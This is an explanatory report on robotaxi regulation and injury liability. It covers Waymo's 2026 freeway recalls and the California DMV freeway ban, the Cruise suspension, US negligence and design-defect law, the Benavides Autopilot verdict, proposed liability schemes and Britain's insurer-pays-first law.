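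The company can still be prosecuted, because American companies can commit crimes, including homicide. In 2020, the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment had started. Proving that a company was criminally at fault is harder, because knowledge of a defect may be spread among many employees who each made a reasonable decision. The punishment after a conviction can also be limited. PG&E paid a fine of about $3.5 million, and nobody went to prison.

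Notices could make such a case easier to prove. A company that had received 30 notices about a dangerous maneuver could hardly claim ignorance if one of its cars later killed someone while making the same maneuver.

Prosecuting a company is simpler when it has misled officials. In 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report about a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, and agreed to pay $500,000. Perjury in a California permit application would be similar. Legislators have preferred civil penalties for obstructing first responders. The spring version of Senate Bill 1246 specified that a violation was "not a crime", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

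## Recalls, suspensions and the ban on freeway driving

Tickets and notices of noncompliance deal with one car at a time. When a fleet has the same fault, a federal recall can require the company to fix every affected car, and a state can restrict or suspend its permit. Waymo's freeway service was subject to both a recall and state action on its permit in 2026.

### How a software recall works

A company usually starts a recall itself. Once it decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to report this to NHTSA. In the report, it states how many vehicles are involved, what could go wrong, how it found the defect and what it plans to do. NHTSA can also order a recall after its own investigation, but companies usually file first. Waymo's recalls, which it calls "voluntary", are voluntary only in the sense that nobody ordered them.

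NHTSA publishes the report and sends the company an acknowledgement, and it can do both before approving or even seeing a remedy. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated June 17, acknowledged the recall while the remedy was "currently under development".

The company must then send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and three annual ones. In an ordinary recall, these show how many owners have had their cars repaired, and getting owners to do so is often the hard part. Waymo owns its cars and updated all of them within two weeks in June, so a 100% completion rate shows only that it installed the new software. If the fault continues, NHTSA can open a recall query, as it did over the school buses.

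A company can also fix its software long before it files a recall report. Waymo's May 2025 recall covered 1,212 cars with software older than its November 7, 2024 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The newer software was six months old when Waymo filed, so the recall was mainly a public record of a fault the company had already fixed.

### How California restricts or suspends a permit

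The California DMV can act without waiting for a company to admit a defect. Under the 2026 rules, it can reduce the number of cars in an area, shorten their hours, require a test driver on board, or limit the operational design domain by location, type of road or weather. The rules don't mention speed, but the list is open-ended, so the department could presumably impose a speed limit. If these measures are not enough, it can suspend or revoke the permit.

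The California DMV normally gives 30 days' notice of a restriction, but it can impose one immediately if the cars pose an "imminent hazard" or the company has misrepresented safety information. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The department's director, or an employee the director appoints, runs the hearing, so the review is not independent.

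An open federal recall of an automated driving system (ADS) is also grounds for immediately suspending the affected cars. Waymo's latest freeway recall covers its whole fleet and still has no final remedy, so the department could apparently suspend every Waymo in the state. That would be excessive for a fault that concerns freeways. The rule also gives companies a reason to delay a recall until they have a fix, because the five-day federal deadline starts only when the company decides it has found a defect.

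| | Federal recall | California permit action |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually starts it | The company | The DMV |
| Where it applies | Nationwide | California only |
| Do the cars have to stop? | Not automatically | Yes, wherever the order applies |
| Who judges the fix | The company, though NHTSA can investigate later | The DMV, before it lifts the order |

### The first freeway incidents

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It had been testing on California freeways since at least August 2024, according to *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026). Police1 reported that passengers could now travel the 45 miles from central San Francisco to San Jose's airport on Route 101. Waymo later added freeway rides in Miami and Austin.

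The incidents behind the first recall began in Phoenix. One Waymo drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on April 11, 2026, and five more did the same on April 19. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. Press reports that count two freeway pauses in 2026 leave out this earlier restriction.

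On May 18, seven Waymos drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. That month, a Waymo carrying a couple in San Francisco sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee met on May 19 and restricted freeway driving again. The company's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8. According to NHTSA's letter, Waymo filed its report on June 12, within the five-day limit. But 20 days had passed between the committee's meeting and the board's decision. The delay did little harm because Waymo had already restricted freeway driving, but it would have mattered much more if the cars had kept operating as before.

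### The June recall and the return to freeways

The recall covered 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system, all capable of driving on freeways without a human driver. Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and finished on June 29, according to the amended report that NHTSA received on July 2.

The update was supposed to make the cars better at recognizing freeway construction zones and to give those zones priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in one. Waymo separately improved its tracking of planned closures and let remote assistance staff do more for a car that had already entered one.

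Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on June 25 and gradually resumed passenger rides there starting in late July. The company therefore seems to have had about a month to look for remaining problems before carrying passengers on freeways again.

### The November incidents and the ban

Waymo's next recall report lists eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to Rivers. On November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more Waymos entered lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

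The DMV described a similar incident but gave a different date. It said three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). There may have been two groups of three cars, or one of the dates may be wrong. Either way, by Waymo's account, its cars entered closed lanes three days after its newest update.

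The DMV also cited a Waymo's behavior during a "traffic break" on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars weave across every lane with their lights on to slow the traffic behind them, usually so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead. A car that gets past could be moving at freeway speed when it reaches the people working there. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front to stop it. Walford dates the incident to November 6, but Maxwell dates the footage to November 10.

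On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. The order restricts the company's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told KQED that the "imminent hazard" came from the cars repeatedly entering zones with construction workers, vehicles and equipment.

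The public learned of the order only on November 17, when Waymo confirmed that it had also chosen to pause freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Avoiding freeways makes some trips longer and more expensive, particularly to San Francisco's airport.

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. The closed-lane recall covers all 4,488 of its cars, including those with the newer sixth-generation system. For now, the remedy is to keep them off freeways. The other recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal. Waymo had finished installing a fix for that problem on November 6.

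### What Waymo must show to return

The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it has given no timeline. Under the rules, Waymo must submit data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies. The department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules don't set a test or a pass mark.

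A few months without an incident would not be convincing evidence that a remedy works. The incidents in Waymo's November report begin about two months after passengers returned to freeways. If there were none before that, the June remedy would have seemed to have worked over the summer.

A better measure would be how many closures the cars encounter and how many they handle correctly. To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. Some of these could be staged, with cones in unusual patterns or patrol cars running a traffic break. The DMV has the power to demand such data, and publishing a summary would let outsiders judge whether the evidence had improved since July.

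### Why the first remedy failed

Waymo has said little publicly about why the June remedy failed. It attributed the later incidents to "unusual circumstances" and, according to Potter, called them "largely isolated incidents". In both versions of the June report, the section for describing the cause is blank. Elsewhere, the report says the cars wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. Fixing one of these faults would not necessarily fix the other.

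The remedy may have worked for the closures Waymo had studied but not for others. The November recall concerns closed lanes, a broader category than the construction zones in the June recall. A later software release could also have undone part of the fix.

The incident counts suggest at best a partial improvement. There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. Waymo's total mileage grew by about half between the two periods. If its freeway mileage grew at the same rate, incidents per mile fell by somewhat less than half. This estimate is uncertain because several cars often made the same mistake on the same day, so there were fewer independent failures than incidents.

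Only Waymo appears to have tested the remedy before the cars returned. NHTSA acknowledged the recall before receiving a description of the finished remedy, and in July it was still planning its first tests of how driverless cars behave. California does not require approval for software updates.

The DMV's role in the summer is less clear. Groveman referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents, which could mean that the department had been involved. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo said it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified regulators. If the DMV reviewed the fix before July, it missed the problem too.

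### The Cruise suspension in 2023

The DMV treated Cruise much more harshly. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her. It moved because its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, and leaving the traffic lane is often the safest response to a minor collision.

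Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The department later said the company had shown officials video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing all of it, but that employees who knew about the dragging had failed to point it out.

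On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, citing the danger to the public and the misrepresentation. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and recalled the software in 950 cars. It never restarted its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

Waymo's freeway incidents led to a much narrower order, mainly because nobody was reported hurt and the DMV did not accuse the company of hiding anything. The rules have also changed. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can order such a reduction.

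Cruise's experience gives companies a strong reason to disclose incidents fully. It also shows how heavily the DMV depends on evidence from the companies, since the car's cameras may have the only clear view of an incident.

### Whether the system worked

Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the May incidents, and the DMV acted within days of the incidents it cited in November. The order removed the cars from the roads where they had the problem but left them on city streets, where they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. No injuries have been reported. On this view, regulators stopped a dangerous pattern in time without shutting down a useful service.

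But the lack of injuries is weak evidence that the incidents carried little risk. There were 24 in the two periods. If each had a 5% chance of injuring someone, there would still be a 29% chance of getting through all 24 without an injury:

0.95^24 = 0.29

A 5% risk per incident would be intolerable to anyone working behind the cones, and the record can't rule it out.

The critics' case is strongest for the period before November. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April and again in May. Each time, it apparently decided for itself when to lift the restriction, and its cars entered closed lanes again. The DMV had been able to impose an immediate restriction since April 28. A formal order in May would have put little extra burden on Waymo, which was already limiting freeway driving, and the department could have demanded evidence before the cars returned.

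Hogan expects companies to solve situations like these as they come, "recall by recall". That may be unavoidable for rare cases, such as an officer disappearing from view halfway through a signal. But construction zones are routine on freeways, so Waymo could have tested many more variations before relying on the June fix.

California could require a company that suspends driving because of a safety defect to get the DMV's consent before resuming. Companies might then hesitate to pause voluntarily, since they could not end the pause themselves. A deadline for the department's decision, perhaps 30 days after it receives the test results, would reduce that concern.

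## Who pays when a driverless car injures someone under American law

State law mostly determines who is liable when a robotaxi injures someone. Scholars have proposed new liability standards for automated driving, but no legislature had adopted the main ones by May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Claimants therefore have to rely on rules that courts developed for careless drivers and faulty goods.

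### Whom to sue

After an ordinary crash, the injured person usually claims against the other driver, whose insurer pays. A robotaxi crash can involve many more potential defendants.

| Possible defendant | What the injured person would have to show |
|---|---|
| Robotaxi operator | It ran the fleet carelessly, for instance by ignoring a known fault |
| Developer of the automated driving system (ADS) | The software was defective, or the company tested it carelessly |
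| Carmaker | A part such as the brakes failed |
| Fleet contractor | It maintained the car badly |
| Remote assistant's employer | The assistant gave the car a careless answer |
| Another driver | That person drove carelessly |

Waymo develops its automated driving system and also operates most of its service, so there the developer and operator can't blame each other. Where several companies share the work, an injured person's lawyer will usually sue all of them and leave them to dispute their shares of the liability. Their contracts may determine which company ultimately pays, but they don't bind an injured pedestrian, who never agreed to them.

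Another driver may share the fault. Kropka's *Cruise”ing for “Waymo” Lawsuits* recounts that a human-driven car hit the pedestrian first in the 2023 Cruise crash. In California, each defendant at fault is liable for all of the victim's medical bills and lost earnings, but only for its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If the other driver has no money, a robotaxi company that was 20% at fault could have to pay the whole hospital bill. In Florida, it would generally owe only 20% of the bill.

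### Negligence

Claims against drivers normally rest on negligence, while claims against manufacturers more often allege a defective product, according to a legal primer from the National Academies. An automated driving system (ADS) is a product that also does the driving, so an injured person can try both kinds of claim.

To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them reasonable care and failed to take it, and that this failure caused their injury. Reasonable care means what a careful person would have done, which may be more than most people do. Glancing at a phone while driving would be careless even if half of all drivers did it.

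Software is not a legal person, so a claimant generally has to show that the company behind it was careless. Advocate Magazine's *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, an article for plaintiffs' lawyers, suggests alleging that the company ignored earlier incidents or failed to supervise its remote assistance. A lawsuit over a single crash can therefore involve months of corporate decisions. The equivalent case against a human driver is much simpler. In many states, a driver who runs a red light without an excuse and hits someone is automatically negligent, because they broke a traffic law meant to prevent such crashes.

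Some robotaxi cases would be almost as simple. In Austin, a Waymo passed a school bus because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. If the car had hit a child, the family could have based its claim on that one mistake, since employers are normally liable for their employees' carelessness at work.

Passengers may also have an easier case than pedestrians. California requires a business that carries people for payment to use "utmost care" for their safety, a higher standard than reasonable care. Applying this rule to a robotaxi company makes sense, but it's not yet clear how courts will do so.

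### How to show that a design is defective

A product liability claimant must show a defect but does not have to prove carelessness. A single car with a badly fitted sensor has a manufacturing defect. If every car in the fleet misreads the same kind of road closure, the claim is about the design, and courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. California uses both tests and calls the second "risk-benefit". Under that test, the claimant has to show only that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps claimants a great deal, because the company knows far more about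 its design than they do.

The choice of test can decide a case. In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (California Court of Appeal, 2026), a two-year-old climbed into a Tesla, put it in gear and drove it into his mother. She relied only on the consumer-expectation test and lost before the jury could decide. The court held that ordinary people have no settled expectations about how a car should guard against a toddler who gets in and starts it. The trial judge had said the mother "may be right" that the car was defective, but she had given up her chance to use the other test.

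The consumer-expectation test can cover gross failures, such as a car that loses its steering as it leaves the dealership. It would probably cover a robotaxi that drove through a red light into a crosswalk, but probably not a dispute over how early the software should have predicted a cyclist's turn, because few people know what to expect in that situation. This may change as more people use robotaxis. California courts have applied the test to airbags partly because airbags had become common.

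Florida lets a claimant win on consumer expectations alone. Many other states require proof of a "reasonable alternative design", a practical change that would have reduced or prevented the harm. Robert Rabin, a law professor at Stanford, argued in Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets* that this proof is especially hard to provide for software that learns, and that judges and juries are poorly equipped to assess it. An expert can point to a missing guard on a saw, but may find no single part that distinguishes a better-trained neural network from the old one.

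The software update a company releases after a crash may be the best evidence that a safer design was possible. Federal courts generally do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, because that might discourage repairs. California courts allow it in strict product-liability cases. A recall that fixes a robotaxi's software within weeks could therefore help an injured person much more in a California court than in a federal one.

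A company could also argue that it sells rides rather than cars, and that product liability does not cover services. This argument seems a poor reason to excuse a company that designed the software, but it gives claimants another reason to plead negligence as well.

### The Santa Monica collision

In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a Santa Monica elementary school during morning drop-off when she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Police said she was outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). She stood up and walked to the sidewalk, and Waymo later reported minor injuries. It was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to federal records in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

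Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her (quoted in Education Week, 2026). It said a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model.

These figures imply that Waymo's car reacted about 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive person would have, which is easy to believe, since people often need a second or more to react to a surprise. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 meters per second every second. At that rate, a car travels about 3.6 meters while slowing from 17 to 6 mph, but only 1.3 meters while slowing from 17 to 14. The human in Waymo's comparison must therefore have traveled another 2.3 meters before braking, which takes 0.3 seconds at 17 mph.

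But the comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so in the distance the Waymo took to slow from 17 to 6 mph, it could have stopped completely from:

√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

If the car had been going just over 1 mph slower when it started to brake, it would probably have stopped before reaching her. The attentive human driver Waymo used for comparison reacts more slowly than the car, but could have stopped in time from roughly 12 or 13 mph.

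The strongest claim against Waymo would therefore concern its speed before the child appeared. NHTSA raised the same issue in the notice that opened its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency said it would examine whether the car used "appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Staying under the speed limit would not settle the matter, because California also forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions.

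The outcome could depend on whether the court compares the car with an average driver or a careful one. Waymo would probably do well against an average driver, who reacts more slowly and may not slow down much for a row of parked cars. But a careful driver who saw double-parked cars and children might have slowed to 12 mph, and a jury could reasonably find that Waymo should have done the same. Negligence law uses the careful driver as its standard, so Waymo's comparison leaves out the most important decision, which is how much to slow down in advance.

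A design claim could also compare the car with a feasible better system. Waymo's software can store the location of every school and its drop-off times. Driving 200 meters at 12 mph instead of 17 takes about 11 seconds longer, a delay worth accepting to avoid collisions with children. Waymo could reply that a jury sees only the one street where the lower speed would have helped, while its cars pass thousands of schools and could hold up traffic at all of them. That is a fair point, but Waymo would have to prove it under California's risk-benefit test.

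The child's own conduct could reduce her compensation, although a court would judge her against other children her age. The driver of the double-parked SUV might also bear some of the blame. But because her injuries were minor, the damages might not cover the cost of the experts needed to argue these points.

### Why a delayed ambulance makes a hard case

A robotaxi can also harm somebody it never touches. Suppose a robotaxi delays an ambulance by three minutes, and the patient, whose heart has stopped, dies. Suppose also that 30 out of 100 such patients survive if the ambulance is on time and 20 if it is three minutes late (these figures are invented).

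The delay kills 10 of every 100 patients. But 80 of the 100 die after a delay, and 70 of those would have died anyway. The chance that the delay killed this particular man is:

10 / 80 = 12.5%

His family would normally have to show that it was more likely than not, meaning a chance of over 50%. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) set out Florida's version of the rule in a product-liability case. A "mere possibility" is not enough, and if the probabilities are at best even, the judge must rule for the defendant.

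If 20% of patients survive after a three-minute delay, the family could win only if more than 60% would survive without it, so the delay would have to cut the survival rate by more than two thirds. The family would also have to prove that the ambulance would otherwise have arrived on time. A blocked crew may find another route, as one did in Austin in March 2026.

This result is hard to defend as policy. A company whose cars caused 100 such delays would kill about ten people, yet none of the families could prove its case. Some states partly address this with a doctrine called "loss of chance", which they use mainly in medical cases. It pays the family a share of full damages equal to the lost chance of survival. If full damages were $2 million and the delay removed a 10% chance of survival, the family would receive $200,000. Courts in Florida, Texas and California have declined to adopt the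 doctrine in medical cases, so robotaxi claimants there would struggle to use it.

A public fine avoids the problem because nobody has to prove what happened to the patient. California's new penalty for obstructing first responders requires no such proof, but it applies only after 30 minutes, so it would not cover this case.

### Who holds the evidence

The company holds nearly all the useful evidence about how its car drove. California requires driverless cars to carry a recorder that stores sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, according to the California DMV. The data could show whether the car detected a pedestrian, but would not show why the company chose a certain speed near schools or whether other cars had made the same mistake. The recording rule doesn't help when a car delays an ambulance, because there is no collision.

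An injured person's lawyer should write to the company quickly and ask it to preserve its video, software logs and remote-assistance messages. If the case goes to court, each side can demand relevant documents from the other during a stage called discovery. The company can ask the judge to keep trade secrets confidential, which protects its business but makes it harder for the next injured person to learn about the fault.

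Proving that a car's software was badly designed is expensive, and injury lawyers usually take a share of the winnings instead of charging by the hour. If, hypothetically, a case were worth $30,000 and the expert analysis cost $50,000, no sensible lawyer would pursue a claim over the software's design. The company may still pay to avoid the expense of defending the case, but the claimant has little bargaining power.

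### Why few cases reach judgment

Most injury claims end in a settlement, often confidential, in which the defendant pays and the claimant drops the case. Robotaxi companies have especially strong reasons to settle. A trial could reveal internal records, and a ruling against the company over one car could help claimants injured by any car running the same software.

The known cases fit this pattern. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death in 2018. Cruise settled with the pedestrian it dragged, reportedly for at least $8 million. In an earlier case, a motorcyclist sued General Motors after one of its self-driving test cars hit him in San Francisco. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reports that the two sides strongly disputed whether the automated driving system or the human safety driver was responsible. They settled in 2018, so no court decided the question.

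In 2025, a San Francisco cyclist sued Waymo, alleging that she was seriously injured when a passenger opened a car door into her path and that a system meant to warn passengers about approaching cyclists had failed. The car had already stopped, so her claim concerned the taxi service rather than the driving.

No jury appears to have found a company liable so far for an injury caused by a robotaxi with no human driver. Settling may get injured people paid sooner, but it leaves lawyers and insurers unsure what a court would decide. Settlements could also distort the law if companies settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones they expect to win, because the first published rulings would then make the companies look less liable than they are.

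Passengers may also face a barrier to suing, because some book driverless rides through Uber or Lyft, whose standard terms require arbitration of most disputes. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whose rulings are usually confidential and do not bind later cases. During Uber's 2016 trials in Pittsburgh, passengers in its self-driving cars reportedly had to waive the right to sue even for negligence. Pedestrians and cyclists have normally agreed to none of these terms, so if a passenger and a pedestrian are hurt in the same crash, the pedestrian's claim could go to court while the passenger's goes to private arbitration.

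### The Benavides verdict and the supervising driver

The best-known American verdict on automated driving concerns a Level 2 car, whose driver had to watch the road. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

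In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The victims' losses came to $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. McGee had already settled, and Tesla had reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement before trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

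Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. Blaming the driver had worked for Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never used Autopilot. They could accept that McGee had driven badly and still argue that Tesla's design had encouraged him to.

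The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let a jury hear the case because an accident can have more than one legal cause. The plaintiffs' experts said Tesla allowed Autopilot to run on roads it was not designed for, even though the car could tell which road it was on. They also criticized Tesla's system for keeping drivers attentive, which shut Autopilot off for the rest of the drive after three warnings. McGee could reset it by pulling over, which took him about two and a half minutes on average. Tesla later introduced a one-week suspension, so a stricter design was feasible.

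The case also shows how much depends on crash data. Tesla had said it could not find some of the data, but the plaintiffs hired a specialist who recovered it from the car's computer. Few people with smaller claims could afford such a specialist.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a summary of the case, still listed the appeal as pending in the summer. The Chamber objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla should not pay punitive damages because the jury mainly blamed the driver. That argument is not fully convincing, because a company can act very badly and still contribute less to a crash than a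 driver who was looking at the floor.

Three state attorneys general want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement already limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensatory damages, which would make the total $172 million (Michigan Public, 2025). The plaintiffs say the limit is three times all the compensatory damages, which would leave the award unchanged.

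Tesla has since settled other cases. In September 2026, it settled a lawsuit over a Model S that hit a parked fire truck in California with Autopilot on, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go forward, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026).

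If a robotaxi had caused the Key Largo crash, there would have been no driver like McGee to bear two thirds of the blame, so the company might have owed the full $129 million in compensation. But punitive damages could be harder to win, because much of the case against Tesla was that it had led drivers to trust a system they were supposed to supervise, and robotaxi passengers are supposed to trust the car. A victim would need other evidence of serious misconduct, such as proof that the company knew about a dangerous fault and kept its cars on the road.

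### Whether the company can pay

An injured person who wins a lawsuit can collect little from a defendant with no money. California requires a company with a deployment permit to show that it can pay $5 million for injuries, deaths and property damage. The company can use an insurance policy, a surety bond (a promise by another company to pay if it doesn't) or proof that it can cover the cost itself. The California DMV requires this in addition to the coverage for testing and the ordinary insurance that every car owner needs.

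The $5 million is the minimum a company must show it can pay, and a court can award more. California's minimum for an ordinary driver is far lower, at $30,000 for one person's injuries. But the $5 million requirement is the same whether a company runs ten cars or several thousand, and it would have covered less than 4% of the compensation in Benavides. This hardly matters for Waymo, because Alphabet can pay, but it could matter a lot if a small developer caused one catastrophic crash and went bankrupt. The state could fix this by raising the requirement as a fleet grows.

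Waymo's low rate of liability claims should make its cars cheaper to insure, but insurance coverage does not establish who was at fault. An insurer can still dispute a claim, and the injured person would then have to prove it.

### Treating the computer as a driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Phil Koopman proposed in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) that legislatures simplify that proof by creating a legal category called a "computer driver". If an ADS drove in a way that would be negligent for a human, the victim could sue the manufacturer for negligence. The manufacturer could still reduce the award by showing that the victim or another driver was partly at fault.

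Koopman and Widen explain in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* that the standard is an attentive and unimpaired human driver. A robotaxi that passed a stopped school bus and hit a child would be judged on the video of what it did. The child's family would not have to find the faulty line of code or propose a better design, so even a modest claim could be worth pursuing.

A company could lose lawsuits even though its cars prevent many more injuries than they cause. Koopman and Widen respond to this objection in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety*, arguing that courts do not excuse people for having prevented more harm than they caused. Someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They are right about compensation, because the injured person does not benefit when strangers avoid injury, and a company that causes few crashes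 will have few to pay for.

The Cato Institute describes more general problems with making carmakers liable for negligence. Courts might set the standard too high, or defer to industry custom that lags behind what is efficient. Holding the car to the standard of a human driver avoids the second problem, because courts already have a century of experience with careless driving. But that standard could be too low for an automated driving system, which can see in every direction and react faster than a person. Victims would still need product liability for crashes that a better system would have avoided but no human could have.

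### Judging the fleet as a whole

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in 2017 that courts should judge a driverless car's design by the performance of the whole fleet rather than by the circumstances of one crash, because the same operating system drives every car in the fleet. If testing before launch showed that the cars were at least twice as safe as conventional ones, the company would have met its duty to design them reasonably. It would also have to warn consumers about the remaining risk, for instance by disclosing the cost of insuring the car.

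The main advantage is that a company would know before launch what it had to achieve, so fear of lawsuits would be less likely to delay a technology that saves lives. If a court accepted Waymo's record as evidence, the company would easily meet the threshold, since 82% fewer injury crashes means its cars are between five and six times as safe.

The company would still be liable for hardware failures and programming errors, so lawyers would argue over what counts as an error. A victim would call Waymo's school-bus fault a programming error, and the company could call it the unfortunate result of a reasonable design. Testing before launch would also provide little evidence about later updates.

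Rabin and Kenneth Abraham, a law professor at the University of Virginia, think the threshold is too lenient. They point out that courts do not normally excuse a design because it is safer than an obsolete one. A saw's guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard. Geistfeld would reply that his threshold is for a transitional period, and that courts should adopt a different one once driverless cars become normal. Until then, though, a child hit near a school might get no compensation because the same cars had been safe elsewhere. Fleet data would be more useful as evidence about a design than as a defense that ends the case.

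### Paying without proof of fault

In 2018, Abraham and Rabin proposed replacing these lawsuits with a national fund. Manufacturers of Level 4 and 5 cars would pay into it, and the fund would compensate anyone whose bodily injury arose from the operation of such a car. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. They would receive their medical costs and lost wages, with payments on a fixed scale for serious pain and suffering. In return, they would give up the right to sue over the same injury. The plan would not cover property damage.

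Abraham and Rabin argue that making the company pay for all crashes would also improve safety. A company that pays only for negligent crashes has little financial reason to study the ones it can't yet avoid. If it pays for all of them, any research that prevents crashes saves it money. Knowing why a neural network made a mistake also becomes less important.

One objection is that manufacturers would pay more than human drivers do for the same kind of crash, which could slow the spread of safer cars. The cost looks manageable, at least for Waymo, which had 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. At an invented average of $100,000 per crash, paying for all of them would cost about 7 cents a mile, or roughly 80 cents a ride at its current mileage per trip. Many of those crashes were probably another driver's fault, so Waymo's cost could be lower if those drivers' insurers paid.

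Victims with strong cases could receive less under a fixed scale than from a jury. Ending lawsuits would also end discovery, which can reveal faults that regulators missed. To make up for this, a fund would need to publish its claims data and let investigators examine the cars' records.

The fund would not fully solve the ambulance problem either. The man's family would not have to prove fault, but they would still have to show that his death arose from the robotaxi's operation.

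The largest practical obstacle is timing, because Abraham and Rabin would start the fund only when about a quarter of all registered vehicles were highly automated. Waymo's 4,488 cars are roughly one in 60,000 vehicles on American roads. Congress could create a fund for robotaxis alone much sooner, because only a few companies run them.

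## British, German and EU laws that assign liability in advance

Abraham and Rabin wanted victims to be paid without proof of fault once driverless cars became common. Britain and Germany already have laws that come close to this, passed before the cars arrived. The EU has instead made it easier to win a claim against the maker of a defective product, and software now counts as a product.

### Britain's insurer pays first

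Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car must compensate anyone injured in an accident the car causes. The injured person has to show that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident, but not that anybody was careless or that the software was defective. After settling the claim, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as another driver or the carmaker.

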